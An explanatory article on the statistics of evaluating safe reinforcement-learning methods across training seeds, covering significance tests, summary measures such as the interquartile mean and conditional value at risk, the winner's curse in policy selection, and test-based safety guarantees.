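Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of 12 points, a difference has to exceed about 11 points to be significant in a t-test. A true improvement of 8 points could reach significance only if chance inflated the estimate. This may partly explain why the estimated improvement fell to 9.5 points with Tetteh and Fleming's additional runs.

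Colas and colleagues also measured how often two groups of runs from the same algorithm look different by chance, as happened in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues. They trained one algorithm 42 times, repeatedly split the results at random into two groups, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test wrongly found a difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test did so slightly more often than the intended 5%.

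Skewed results make false alarms more common. In the 2019 simulations, Welch's test had a false-alarm rate of about 10% when at least one distribution was skewed, even with many runs. Violation rates close to zero are likely to be skewed, because they can't go below zero but can occasionally be very high. Colas and colleagues suggest using a stricter significance level for skewed results, such as 1%.

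They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. An exact permutation test, like the one in the driving study, keeps false alarms at the intended rate, but with three runs per method it can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if every run of one method is safer than every run of the other. There are only 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided test is 2/20, or 0.1.

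Experimenters usually estimate the standard deviations in the power formula from a few pilot runs. An estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In an example by Colas and colleagues, that error would lead an experimenter to plan for 7 runs per method when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most experiments in this field have in total.

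Experimenters can also pair runs by training both methods on the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. Patterson and colleagues explain that this helps if a seed makes the task harder or easier for both methods, for example through a difficult starting position. Reveron-Fonseca paired runs and found that detecting differences of 20, 10 and 5 points in success would take 3, 11 and 43 seeds, respectively. Repeating each test three times would reduce the 43 seeds only to 36, because most of the variation was between seeds.

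Pairing runs by seed doesn't seem to have made the comparison in that study more precise. The two networks' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the seed had no common effect on them, the paired difference would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, which is close to the value of about 12.2 implied by the published confidence interval. Pairing is also unlikely to help much in the driving experiments, where seed 789 produced the safest baseline policy but the least safe policy with the bonus.

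Comparing how often two methods produce bad runs requires the largest experiments. Suppose one method produces them 20% of the time and another 10%. Each method's variance is q(1 − q), where q is its share of bad runs, so the approximation gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.1², or about 197 runs per method. An experiment large enough to detect an improvement in the mean may therefore be far too small to show whether a method prevents bad runs.

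### Twenty seeds on eight robot tasks

Few experiments on safety tasks are large enough to test these calculations. For their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on the easiest level of eight robot tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to complete 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each.

Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean final score was about 90% of that mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The estimate was least certain for Spider Lift, a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. With two seeds, the half-width for that task was 382% of the mean.

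Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the gains are small on most tasks after five seeds, though they use ten for their main results. At ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks, in which a simple robot travels to goals or circles a point. It was about 30% on Spider Lift, on a task in which the robot pushes a block, and on one in which a two-legged walker avoids hazard zones. The main text also reports about 30% for the hardest tasks at twenty seeds. Intervals normally shrink by about a third between ten and twenty runs, so either the later runs varied more or one of these figures is imprecise.

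The interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty on two tasks: the block-pushing task and one in which a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards. The first three runs happened to agree, and nothing in their interval indicated a problem.

If results follow a bell curve, a t-interval from three runs is narrower than one from twenty only about 3.5% of the time. This should happen even less often for a task's average over eight algorithms. Occasional failed runs are a more likely explanation for a narrower three-run interval, and Tomilin and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks the robot sometimes fails to learn a useful policy. If 10% of runs fail, there is a 61% chance that the first three all succeed and at least one of the next seventeen fails.

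The published widths don't show how many seeds are needed to measure safety. Each is an average over both reward and cost, so it could be small even when the cost is uncertain, if the reward is precise. Expressing widths as percentages of the mean can also be misleading for costs. An average cost of 1 ± 1 has a half-width of 100% but is far below the budget of 25. An average cost of 23 with a half-width of 22% could be anywhere from 18 to 28, on either side of the budget.

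Even for the mean, adding seeds beyond five still narrows the confidence interval substantially, though much less than adding seeds up to five does. If the standard deviation stays the same, going from five to twenty runs reduces the interval's half-width by 62%, which would lower the average half-width from 22% to about 8%.

The advice to stop at around five seeds is much less suitable when unsafe runs are rare. If one run in ten is unsafe, an experiment with five seeds will contain no unsafe runs 59% of the time, and one with twenty will contain none 12% of the time. On an easy task, the fifteen additional runs may barely change the average cost, but they make a developer much more likely to see an unsafe policy.

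## Which figures should a safety report give?

A developer who has trained and tested ten runs still has to decide how to summarise the results. Suppose the safe-episode fractions are 98, 98, 97, 97, 97, 97, 96, 96, 72 and 68%, and each run had enough test episodes to make sampling error negligible. Eight of the policies are fairly safe, and two violate the safety condition in about 30% of episodes. The last column of this table shows how each summary would change if those two policies had no safe episodes.

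| Summary | Two runs near 70% | Two runs at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| Median | 97% | 97% |
| Interquartile mean | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Standard deviation | 11.4 points | 40.9 points |
| Interquartile range | 1 point | 1 point |
| Lowest and highest run | 68% and 98% | 0% and 98% |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 70% | 0% |
| Share of runs above 95% | 80% | 80% |

The *interquartile mean* leaves out the top and bottom quarter of the results and averages the rest. With ten runs, common software drops the two lowest and the two highest. The two lowest are the bad runs, so the interquartile mean is 96.7% however unsafe they are, and the median doesn't change either.

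The bad runs lower the mean, but no policy has a safe-episode fraction within four points of 91.6%. Ten policies that all scored 91.6% would have the same mean. The standard deviation shows that the runs differ, but not whether the outliers are safer or less safe than the rest. If eight runs were near 70% and two near 97%, the standard deviation and the min-max spread could be the same.

### Robust averages for comparing algorithms

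In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms across many tasks. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much a typical experiment's results depend on luck. Most papers on these games had reported the median score over games from three or five runs, but estimating that median reliably took 50 to 100. The interquartile mean varied much less, so researchers could detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

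They trim the extremes because Atari scores have no natural upper limit. On one game, two algorithms scored more than 50 times as high as an average human, enough to dominate a mean over 55 games. Safe-episode fractions largely avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 100%, so one run in ten can change the mean by at most ten percentage points. Episode costs can be arbitrarily high, and the offline run described earlier reached about 30 times its budget. But a safety report should draw attention to such a run, and trimming would remove it.

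Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval with every average. In the invented example, a bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean extends from about 84% to 97%, because some resamples contain five or more copies of the bad runs. Readers can therefore see from the interval that there may be a problem, which they could not see from the average alone. However, bootstrap intervals are less dependable for one task than for many tasks combined. Agarwal and colleagues needed at least 20 to 30 runs for accurate intervals on single Atari games, but only five to ten for scores combining all 26.

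The paper's other main proposal, the *score distribution*, suits safety better. It plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed that score. In the example, 100% of runs are above 60%, 90% are above 70%, 80% are above 95%, and 20% are above 97%. The two bad runs are visible, and the developer can't hide them by choosing a convenient threshold. The paper also suggests reporting the mean of the worst quarter of runs, and says that no single measure is sufficient. Citing it to support a safety report that gives only the interquartile mean would therefore be a mistake.

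Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant". *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) shows why. It compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for four-legged robots, with five seeds each. An episode succeeded if the robot walked far enough without falling. The paper placed a method in the "top group" if its success rate was not significantly below the best.

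On one robot, the best method succeeded on 91.2% of levels, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across runs. A method with 90.2 ± 0.7% missed the top group, but one with 70.3 ± 26.4% was included because its runs varied so much that the test could not distinguish its average from the best. Gilewicz and colleagues point this out and warn that methods in the group aren't necessarily equal.

### Dispersion and risk across runs

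*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) argues that reliability needs its own measures. It distinguishes *dispersion*, the width of the distribution of results, from *risk*, the severity of the worst part of that distribution. It measures both over time within a run, across runs, and across episodes of a trained policy.

Their measure of risk is the *conditional value at risk*, which comes from finance:

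CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

For risk across runs, X is a run's final performance, and the value at risk, VaR_α(X), is the value that a share α of runs fall at or below. The conditional value at risk for α = 0.2 is the mean final performance of the worst fifth of runs.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies. Median performance is therefore a poor predictor of reliability, and an algorithm can be reliable in one respect but not in another.

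Chan and colleagues measure dispersion with the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They prefer it to the standard deviation because training results often fall into two groups, which a standard deviation describes badly. In the invented example, however, the interquartile range is only one point and doesn't reflect the bad runs. They acknowledge that it cuts off the tails, and they intend it to appear with a measure of risk. A report that gives only the interquartile range would leave out the results that matter most for safety.

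A report should also state what each risk figure covers. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the interquartile range across training runs, but applies the conditional value at risk to repeated test episodes of a fixed policy. The latter therefore describes a policy's worst episodes, not the worst policies that training could produce.

The mean of the worst fifth is imprecise when there are few runs. With five runs, it's just the lowest result. Suppose that 20% of all runs under a configuration have a safe-episode fraction near 70% and the rest are near 97%. The true mean of the worst fifth is then 70%. But a set of ten runs has an 11% chance of containing no bad run and a 27% chance of containing only one. Averaged over many such sets, the estimate would be about 76%, which is too favourable.

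The share of runs above a required level is the easiest figure to use if the developer has a definite requirement. Its uncertainty is also easy to state. If eight runs out of ten meet the requirement, an exact 95% interval for the share of all runs that would meet it is 44% to 97%. The figure doesn't show how far the other runs fall short, and it depends heavily on the level. Raising the level from 95% to 97% in the example lowers the share from 80% to 20%. The developer should therefore choose the level before seeing the results.

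### Why the min-max spread needs the number of runs

The lowest and highest results are easy to understand, and the lowest is often the first thing a safety reviewer wants to know. But the gap between them tends to grow with the number of runs. If results follow a bell curve, the average gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with twenty. A developer who trains twenty runs will, on average, report a gap more than twice as wide as one who trains three, so the more careful experiment will usually look worse.

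Per-run results allow a fairer comparison of worst runs between experiments with different numbers of runs. In the example, the lowest of the ten runs is 68%. The lowest result in a set of five of these runs, averaged over all possible sets, is about 75%. This average is the right figure to compare with the worst run in a five-run experiment.

### Ten runs in a published table

Yun and colleagues' study of provably safe control shows how much the choice of summary matters. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane, so it has to cut the bends to stay in the lane. In the other, a drone flies a loop whose top is above a permitted ceiling.

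Their own method was safe in every test episode, but some of the methods they compared it with were not. Two of these are constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and SAC-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty weight. A third, model predictive shielding, hands over to a recovery controller when it can't confirm that the next action leaves a safe way back. These are the safe-episode fractions, with 95% intervals for the interquartile mean in brackets:

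| Task and method | Interquartile mean across runs | All episodes pooled | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, shielding | 97.8% (97.5–98.2%) | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Lane, CPO | 73.7% (32.5–99.6%) | 64.2% | 0% |
| Lane, SAC-Lagrangian | 16.7% (0–66.7%) | 30.0% | 0% |
| Drone, CPO | 83.3% (33.3–100%) | 70.0% | 0% |

With shielding, the three figures are close, so any of them would describe the runs well. With CPO on the drone, the interquartile mean is 13 points higher than the pooled figure, and at least one policy broke the ceiling in every episode.

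The drone's figures exactly match what seven policies that were always safe and three that never were would produce. The pooled fraction would be 70%. The interquartile mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest runs, would cover five safe policies and one unsafe one, giving 5/6, or 83.3%. Probably, then, three of the ten training runs produced a policy that always failed, though a reader who saw only the interquartile mean might expect each policy to fail on about one loop in six.

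The interquartile mean can also make a method look worse. The SAC-Lagrangian figures match three policies that were always safe and seven that never were. Trimming removes two of the safe policies, leaving an interquartile mean of 1/6. Listing all ten numbers would have made the pattern obvious in both cases.

Yun and colleagues also report the size of the largest violation. One CPO episode ended up 77 metres outside a lane that extends 1.8 metres to each side. On the drone task, a policy trained with a large fixed penalty exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres. Both count as violations in the safe-episode fraction, regardless of size.

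### Leaving out extreme values

Some published plots exclude extreme results. Tetteh and Fleming ran their training with OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a copy of its documentation, a case study plots episode rewards and costs during training, covering four tasks, five seeds and ten million steps. According to the captions, the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations away. Yet the case study uses these plots to compare algorithms partly by their most extreme violations.

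Such a filter can remove the evidence of a substantial problem. Suppose a share p of episodes have the same high cost and all others have the same low cost. The high cost is then √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, however high it is. This exceeds three whenever p is below 10%. If 5% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 10, the mean is 34.5, which is over a budget of 25. The filter removes all the costly episodes, leaving a mean of 10. Real costs vary more, so the filter would usually remove fewer of the bad episodes.

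This filter applies to individual data points and could not remove a whole run from a typical summary, because none of ten results can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from their mean. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page also offers raw data and detailed training logs for its benchmark, so other researchers can analyse the results without the filter.

### When the worst results are partly bad luck

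If each result is noisy, reporting the worst results creates the opposite problem by making a policy look worse than it is. Gilewicz and colleagues measured how well their robots coped with difficult terrain by averaging success over the worst quarter of test levels. In their example, a policy has a true success rate of 50% on each of 2,000 levels and is tested for four episodes per level. Its measured success rate on the worst quarter is only 19%.

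This figure follows from the binomial distribution. By chance, the policy fails all four episodes on 6.25% of levels and succeeds only once on another 25%. The worst quarter consists of all the levels with no successes and some of those with one, so its average is (6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25)/25, or 19%. The average is low because the procedure selects levels where the policy was unlucky, even though all the levels are equally hard.

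Gilewicz and colleagues avoid the bias with *cross-fitting*. They test every level in two independent passes, use the first to find the worst quarter and the second to score it, then swap the passes and average the two scores. In the example, bad luck in one pass doesn't affect the other, so the expected score is the correct 50%.

The same correction works for the worst runs. If ten policies are all safe in 90% of episodes, the two lowest measured scores will average about 85% with 50 test episodes per policy, and about 89% with 1,000. Cross-fitting removes this error, but the ranking may still miss the run that is actually worst if several are similar, which makes the score slightly too favourable.

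### What to publish

No single summary is enough, but the following information lets readers calculate the ones they need and judge what the results mean.

- **Per-run results.** Give the safe-episode fraction, the number of test episodes and the size of the worst violation for each run. The average can then be read alongside the runs behind it. For example, Tetteh and Fleming report that their image-based bonus lowered the catastrophe rate for nine of the ten matched seeds on the hard driving level.
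- **Seeds.** List the training and evaluation seeds and what each controls. Save the network weights too, because seeds may not reproduce a run. When Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, they found little correlation between the two sets of scores.
- **Training environments.** Record which environments each run drew and when each one joined the training set. Without this record, nobody can check whether an unsafe policy missed a hazard or met it too late.
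- **Checkpoint rule.** State how the experimenter chose the saved copy of the policy. Yun and colleagues used ten-episode evaluations to choose one checkpoint per seed, then tested it for 1,000 episodes. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues describe an Atari method that reported its highest score from ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older method in the same way, it did far better than the newer one.
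- **Failed runs.** Include runs that crashed or never learned the task, or say how many are missing and why. Dropping the two bad runs in the invented example would raise the mean from 91.6% to 97%.
- **Test mix.** Give the share of test episodes that contain each hazard, and the results for those episodes separately. Say whether any test environments also appeared in training.
- **Task progress.** Show how well each policy did its job. In Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping task, policies trained with a large fixed penalty were safe in every test episode, but strayed about twice as far from the intended path as the study's own method, which was equally safe.

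## Can one train several policies and deploy the safest?

A developer usually deploys only one policy. If that policy has passed thorough tests, the bad results of other runs with the same configuration may seem irrelevant. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) consider the objection to their own results on image classifiers that one could choose the best seed, because the evidence concerns that specific network.

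The objection is right about claims about a finished policy, such as "this policy violates the safety condition in fewer than 1% of episodes", which need only one training run. If the policy completes 299 independent test episodes without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%. A claim about the training method, such as "this configuration produces safe policies", needs many runs. Differences between runs also affect a developer who wants only one good policy because, as Chan and colleagues point out, high variability means a larger search to find one.

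Test results apply only to the network weights that were tested. If the developer corrects the simulator or adds a sensor and then retrains, the new policy may be much less safe than the old one. Reusing the chosen policy's seed offers little protection, because in the driving experiments even runs with the same seed and settings produced different policies. Continuing to train the chosen policy may preserve more of its behaviour, but the developer would have to test it again to find out how much.

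The developer could instead repeat the whole selection at every update. The method is then "train five policies and keep the best", and supporting a claim about it requires repeating the entire procedure several times. Twenty training runs provide only four independent repetitions. A similar problem arises when experimenters tune a method's settings. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) reports that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommends using separate seeds for the final comparison.

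### Why the best score is too good

Suppose five policies all truly violate the safety condition in 20% of episodes, and the developer tests each on 50 episodes. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.16 standard errors below zero. The policy with the lowest measured rate will therefore appear to violate the condition in about 13% of episodes (20 − 1.16 × 5.7), although it is no safer than the other four.

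Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and it grows with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a multiplier of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, so the best of sixteen such policies would appear to have a rate of about 10%. More testing shrinks the error. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the best of five would appear to have a rate of 18.5%.

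Choosing among checkpoints adds candidates. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints from each of the five runs, and all 100 have a true rate of 20%, the best will appear to have a rate of about 7%. Comparing checkpoints is still worthwhile because policies can get worse during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks and found that common selection practices can miss the best checkpoint by a wide margin. They recommend choosing on separate validation episodes, and they evaluated the chosen checkpoints from 500 other starting states.

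Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when the set had 256. This procedure reused the same items over many rounds, so the figures don't apply directly to a single choice among five policies.

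The remedy is to use the first test only to choose a policy, then test that policy again on fresh episodes. In the example, the second test would give the correct 20% on average, but with 50 episodes its standard error would still be 5.7 points. Hu and Tang likewise found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The second test should therefore be much larger than the first, which is feasible because it involves only one policy.

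The fresh episodes should also take place in fresh environments. If the developer chose a policy because it happened to suit the 50 maps in the first test, a second test on the same maps with different traffic will still overstate its safety. The same problem arises if the policy fails the second test and the developer tries the runner-up on the same episodes, because the second test has then become part of the selection.

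### When choosing helps

In the example, choosing achieved nothing because the policies were equally unsafe. When true violation rates differ, the policy with the best score is usually safer than average. If both the true rates and the testing errors follow a normal distribution, then on average

true advantage = measured advantage × τ²/(τ² + e²)

where τ² is again the between-run variance, e² is the variance from testing, and the advantage is how far the chosen policy's rate lies below the average.

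Suppose the mean violation rate is 20%, τ is 10 points, and each of five policies gets 50 test episodes. The testing variance is then about 30 squared percentage points, so 100/130, or 77%, of the measured advantage is real. The policy with the lowest measured rate will score about 7% and have a true rate of about 10%, which is still half the mean. If the developer later trains only one replacement, its expected rate is 20% again.

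Selecting networks by test score gains little when the true differences between them are tiny. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second.

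There were two exceptions. Fine-tuning BERT-Large, a large language model, was unstable, and the resulting models' true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points. True accuracy also varied more when networks were tested on images unlike their training images. For networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.03 points on similar photographs but 0.26 points on sketches. In the difficult driving experiments, the between-run standard deviation was about 10 points, so choosing among those policies should help considerably.

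Small tests on real hardware can sometimes distinguish real differences between seeds from luck. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm trained to imitate demonstrations. With one type of network, policies from four seeds failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten episodes, which would be very unlikely if all four were equally reliable. With another type, one seed succeeded in seven of ten episodes and the other three in all ten. This second result could be luck, even though it would look like a real difference on its own, because the study included 20 such tests and one result this extreme would be expected by chance.

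Some of the driving policies with few catastrophes hardly drove, so it makes sense to first set a minimum for task performance and then choose the safest policy that meets it.

### Choosing a policy for a real robot

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer. Policies from different seeds behaved quite differently, and some worked better on the real robot than others. Some policies rotated the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in the simulator but required precise timing, so small differences in how the real gripper moved could make it fail.

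Yin and colleagues trained policies from several seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and chose the policy that succeeded most often. A policy that depends on exact timing should do badly in this test even if it does well without noise. They report that success under noise correlates well with performance on the real robot, but they don't give the size of the correlation or the number of seeds, so the evidence supports the approach but doesn't show how reliably it identifies the best policy.

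The policy that ran on the robot was another network, trained to imitate a simulator policy while seeing only camera images. Success rates changed at each step:

| Task | Original policy, simulator | Camera policy, simulator | Camera policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

The camera policy for the drawer had the highest success rate in the simulator and the lowest on the robot. Testing the original policy would also have been a poor guide to the camera policy, which came from a further round of training.

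The real-world trials are a fresh but fairly small test of the finished policies. The peg policy succeeded in 35 of 41 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 94%. The trials also measured success rather than safety. Yin and colleagues excluded attempts in which the robot pushed hard enough to dislodge the fixed parts of the set-up, but a safety test would need to count them.

Results from other experiments are mixed on how well simulators rank policies. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success on two tasks, using a simulation reconstructed from the real scene. Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but the ranking was correct. But the policies used three different network designs, so the result doesn't show that simulation can rank policies that share a design and differ only in seed. According to *Reliable and Scalable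 Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the correlation between matched real and simulated trials can be low, and depends on the task and the policy.

New episodes in the same simulator can't correct its errors. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, for instance, a policy that takes corners too fast for the real floor will look safe however many new maps the developer tries. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the similar point that if the predictive model used to evaluate a decision rule is biased, using separate data for the test doesn't remove the bias.

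### A safety test with a guarantee

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic guarantees of safety in environments not available for training, as long as they are drawn from the same distribution as the available ones. The paper considers several definitions of safety.

A test after training can give such a guarantee. The developer sets aside n environments, trains and chooses a policy without them, and then runs it in each. Let p̂ be the violation rate averaged over these environments, and p the policy's true rate across the whole distribution. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

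p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The policy passes only if the right-hand side is below the required limit. With 1,000 environments, a measured rate of 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is 13.9%. With ten environments, the bound is 49%, even if the developer tests the policy thousands of times in each, because n is the number of environments, not episodes.

The guarantee requires several conditions:

- The test environments are independent draws from the distribution in which the policy will operate. If winter brings more ice than the test included, the bound no longer applies.
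- The developer has not used these environments for training or selection.
- The policy stays the same after the test.
- The developer tests only one policy, or allows for the number tested. If five unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Using δ = 1% for each keeps the total below 5%.

The guarantee limits how often an unsafe policy passes the test, which is different from how often a passing policy is unsafe. Suppose only 10 of 100 policies meet the required limit, and 8 of those pass. If the other 90 are just over the limit, up to 4.5 of them will pass on average, so up to 36% of the policies that pass would be unsafe. This is a worst case, since policies far over the limit would almost never pass. But it means the results of other runs matter even to a developer who will deploy only one policy.

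### Does the safest policy stay safest on another test?

Le and Cao tested this with supervised image classifiers. They trained ten networks with different seeds to recognise handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars, stopping each when it reached a set accuracy. A separate program then tried to prove, for each of 100 test images, that changing every pixel by up to a small amount ε could not change the network's answer. A network's *certified robustness* is the share of images for which the proof succeeds.

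On the digits, certified robustness differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation was 28.9 points for certified robustness but only 0.06 points for ordinary accuracy.

Le and Cao tested whether seeds that score well on some images also score well on others by splitting the 100 images into two halves and correlating the networks' scores on them. The correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 for the digits and 0.31 to 0.83 for the Mars images, depending on ε. (Their discussion of earlier work gives single figures of 96.3% and 45.5%. The first is slightly below all the tabulated results for the digits, and the second is the Mars result for one value of ε.) They conclude that choosing the best seed may not give a network that is more robust on new data, and object that it amounts to tuning the seed after seeing the results.

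The objection about tuning is strong if the developer reports the score used to choose the policy, but testing the chosen policy afresh answers it. The low correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because with only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars networks also differed much less from one another than the digit networks did, so chance in which 50 images were chosen could hide more of the true differences. A larger test set might have identified the better networks.

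The size of the gap doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Certified robustness is very sensitive to ε. On the digits, the average fell from 82% to 22% as ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so networks that withstand slightly different amounts of change can have very different scores. A proof can also fail when the network is robust, because the program stops after five minutes. And the classifiers label one image at a time, while a policy's actions affect the situations it meets later.

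A developer with ten policies can still use the split-half check by dividing the test environments into two halves and seeing whether the policies that are safest on one are also safest on the other. If they are, the differences in safety are probably real for environments of that kind. The developer would need a separate test to find out whether the same policies are also safest on a hazard that neither half contains.

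## Can the differences between runs be reduced?

Choosing the safest of several policies leaves the training method as unpredictable as before. A developer can also change the method to make its runs more alike. This helps only if the unsafe runs become safer, because ten equally dangerous policies would also show no variation in safety.

### Changing which environments a run meets

In the earlier ice example, the generator makes 2% of environments icy, and a policy trained without ice usually fails on it. The table compares four ways of choosing the training environments, using the test suite in which 30% of environments are icy.

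| Training environments for each run | Average safe-episode fraction over many experiments | Standard deviation between runs in one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random, drawn separately for each run | 87.5% | 12.6 points |
| 200 at random, drawn separately for each run | 96.5% | 3.4 points |
| 50, exactly one of them icy | 97% | 0 |
| 50 at random, the same for all runs | 87.5% | 0 |

Using more environments both raises the average and narrows the spread, because fewer runs miss the ice. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) measured a similar effect on task success. A robot arm had to pick up a named object and place it on another, in computer-generated scenes with different objects and backgrounds. The researchers drew three random sets of 50 scenes from a collection of 100. For each set, they trained policies on its first 1, 3, 10, 25 or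 50 scenes and tested them on the 50 scenes outside it. These are the means and standard deviations over the three sets:

| Training scenes | Success on the training scenes | Success on the other 50 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% ± 2.6 | 53.2% ± 5.5 |
| 3 | 88.7% ± 4.7 | 61.3% ± 1.8 |
| 10 | 87.0% ± 3.3 | 72.4% ± 0.4 |
| 25 | 84.3% ± 2.4 | 77.6% ± 0.8 |
| 50 | 80.5% ± 0.4 | 77.9% ± 0.9 |

Three runs give only a rough standard deviation. The largest training sets also share about half their scenes, which makes those runs more alike. But two sets of ten share only about one scene on average, so overlap can't explain the small spread among runs trained on ten scenes. The spread narrowed less consistently on unfamiliar kinds of scene. On three hand-built scenes, the standard deviation was 10.4 points after training on one scene and still 9.2 after training on ten.

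Success on the training scenes fell because the total amount of practice was fixed, so each scene got less of it. A developer who adds environments without adding practice could leave every run with too little experience of a rare hazard.

### Setting a quota for each hazard

A quota fixes how many training environments contain each type of hazard. If exactly one environment in every 50 is icy, the average number of icy environments per run stays the same, but every run includes at least one. In the example, this works better than using 200 random environments.

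In a growing training set, a quota can also control when a type of environment first appears. In the earlier example with 100 additions, the first icy environment came too late or not at all in 29% of runs. If every block of 50 additions had to include one, every run would have an icy environment by addition 50, early enough for the policy to get the 500 practice episodes it needs.

Without a quota, common situations can crowd out rare ones almost completely. *FlowDrive* (2025), which trains a driving planner on recorded trips, reports that a million sampled scenarios might include about 350,000 simple stationary ones and only one lane change with a vehicle ahead. It weights scenarios by the inverse of their type's frequency, so that each type appears about equally often. But weighting can't add variety, so a planner with one recorded lane change would see the same one repeatedly, while a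 simulator could generate new ones.

Quotas also make tests more precise. For a finished policy, the variance of test results can be split into two parts:

σ² = Σ wₜσₜ² + Σ wₜ(μₜ − μ)²

Here wₜ is the share of test episodes with hazard type t, μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the results within that type, and μ is the overall mean. Fixing the number of episodes of each type removes the second part. For a policy that fails in 90% of icy environments and 3% of others, 100 episodes drawn at random from the suite with 30% icy environments give a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 2.2 points when exactly 30 of the 100 are icy.

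*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves this for a fixed model and explicitly does not claim that training on such a sample makes the resulting models vary less. The case for quotas in training assumes that missing a hazard is what makes a run unsafe. A quota also works only for hazards the developer has thought of and can label, and it doesn't control how layouts vary within a type.

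### Giving all runs the same environments

The last row of the first table has no spread, but the policies are no safer on average than with separate draws, because each is still as likely to miss the ice. In 64% of experiments, the shared set includes ice and every run has a safe-episode fraction of 97%. In the other 36%, every run misses the ice and has a fraction of 70.9%.

The same happens when runs share the sequence of environments added to a growing set. Sharing removes differences in which environments the runs train on and when, but the next sequence could produce much safer or less safe policies. In the invented crossed experiment described earlier, the environment draw contributed a variance of 29 squared percentage points, and the other sources together contributed about 17.7. A shared draw would reduce the standard deviation between runs from 6.8 percentage points to 4.2.

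However, the average would become less certain. With five runs and separate draws, its standard error is 3.1 points. With one shared draw, it is √(29 + 17.7/5), or 5.7 points, because all five runs depend on the same draw. An experimenter who calculated the standard error from the spread among those five runs would get only 1.9 points.

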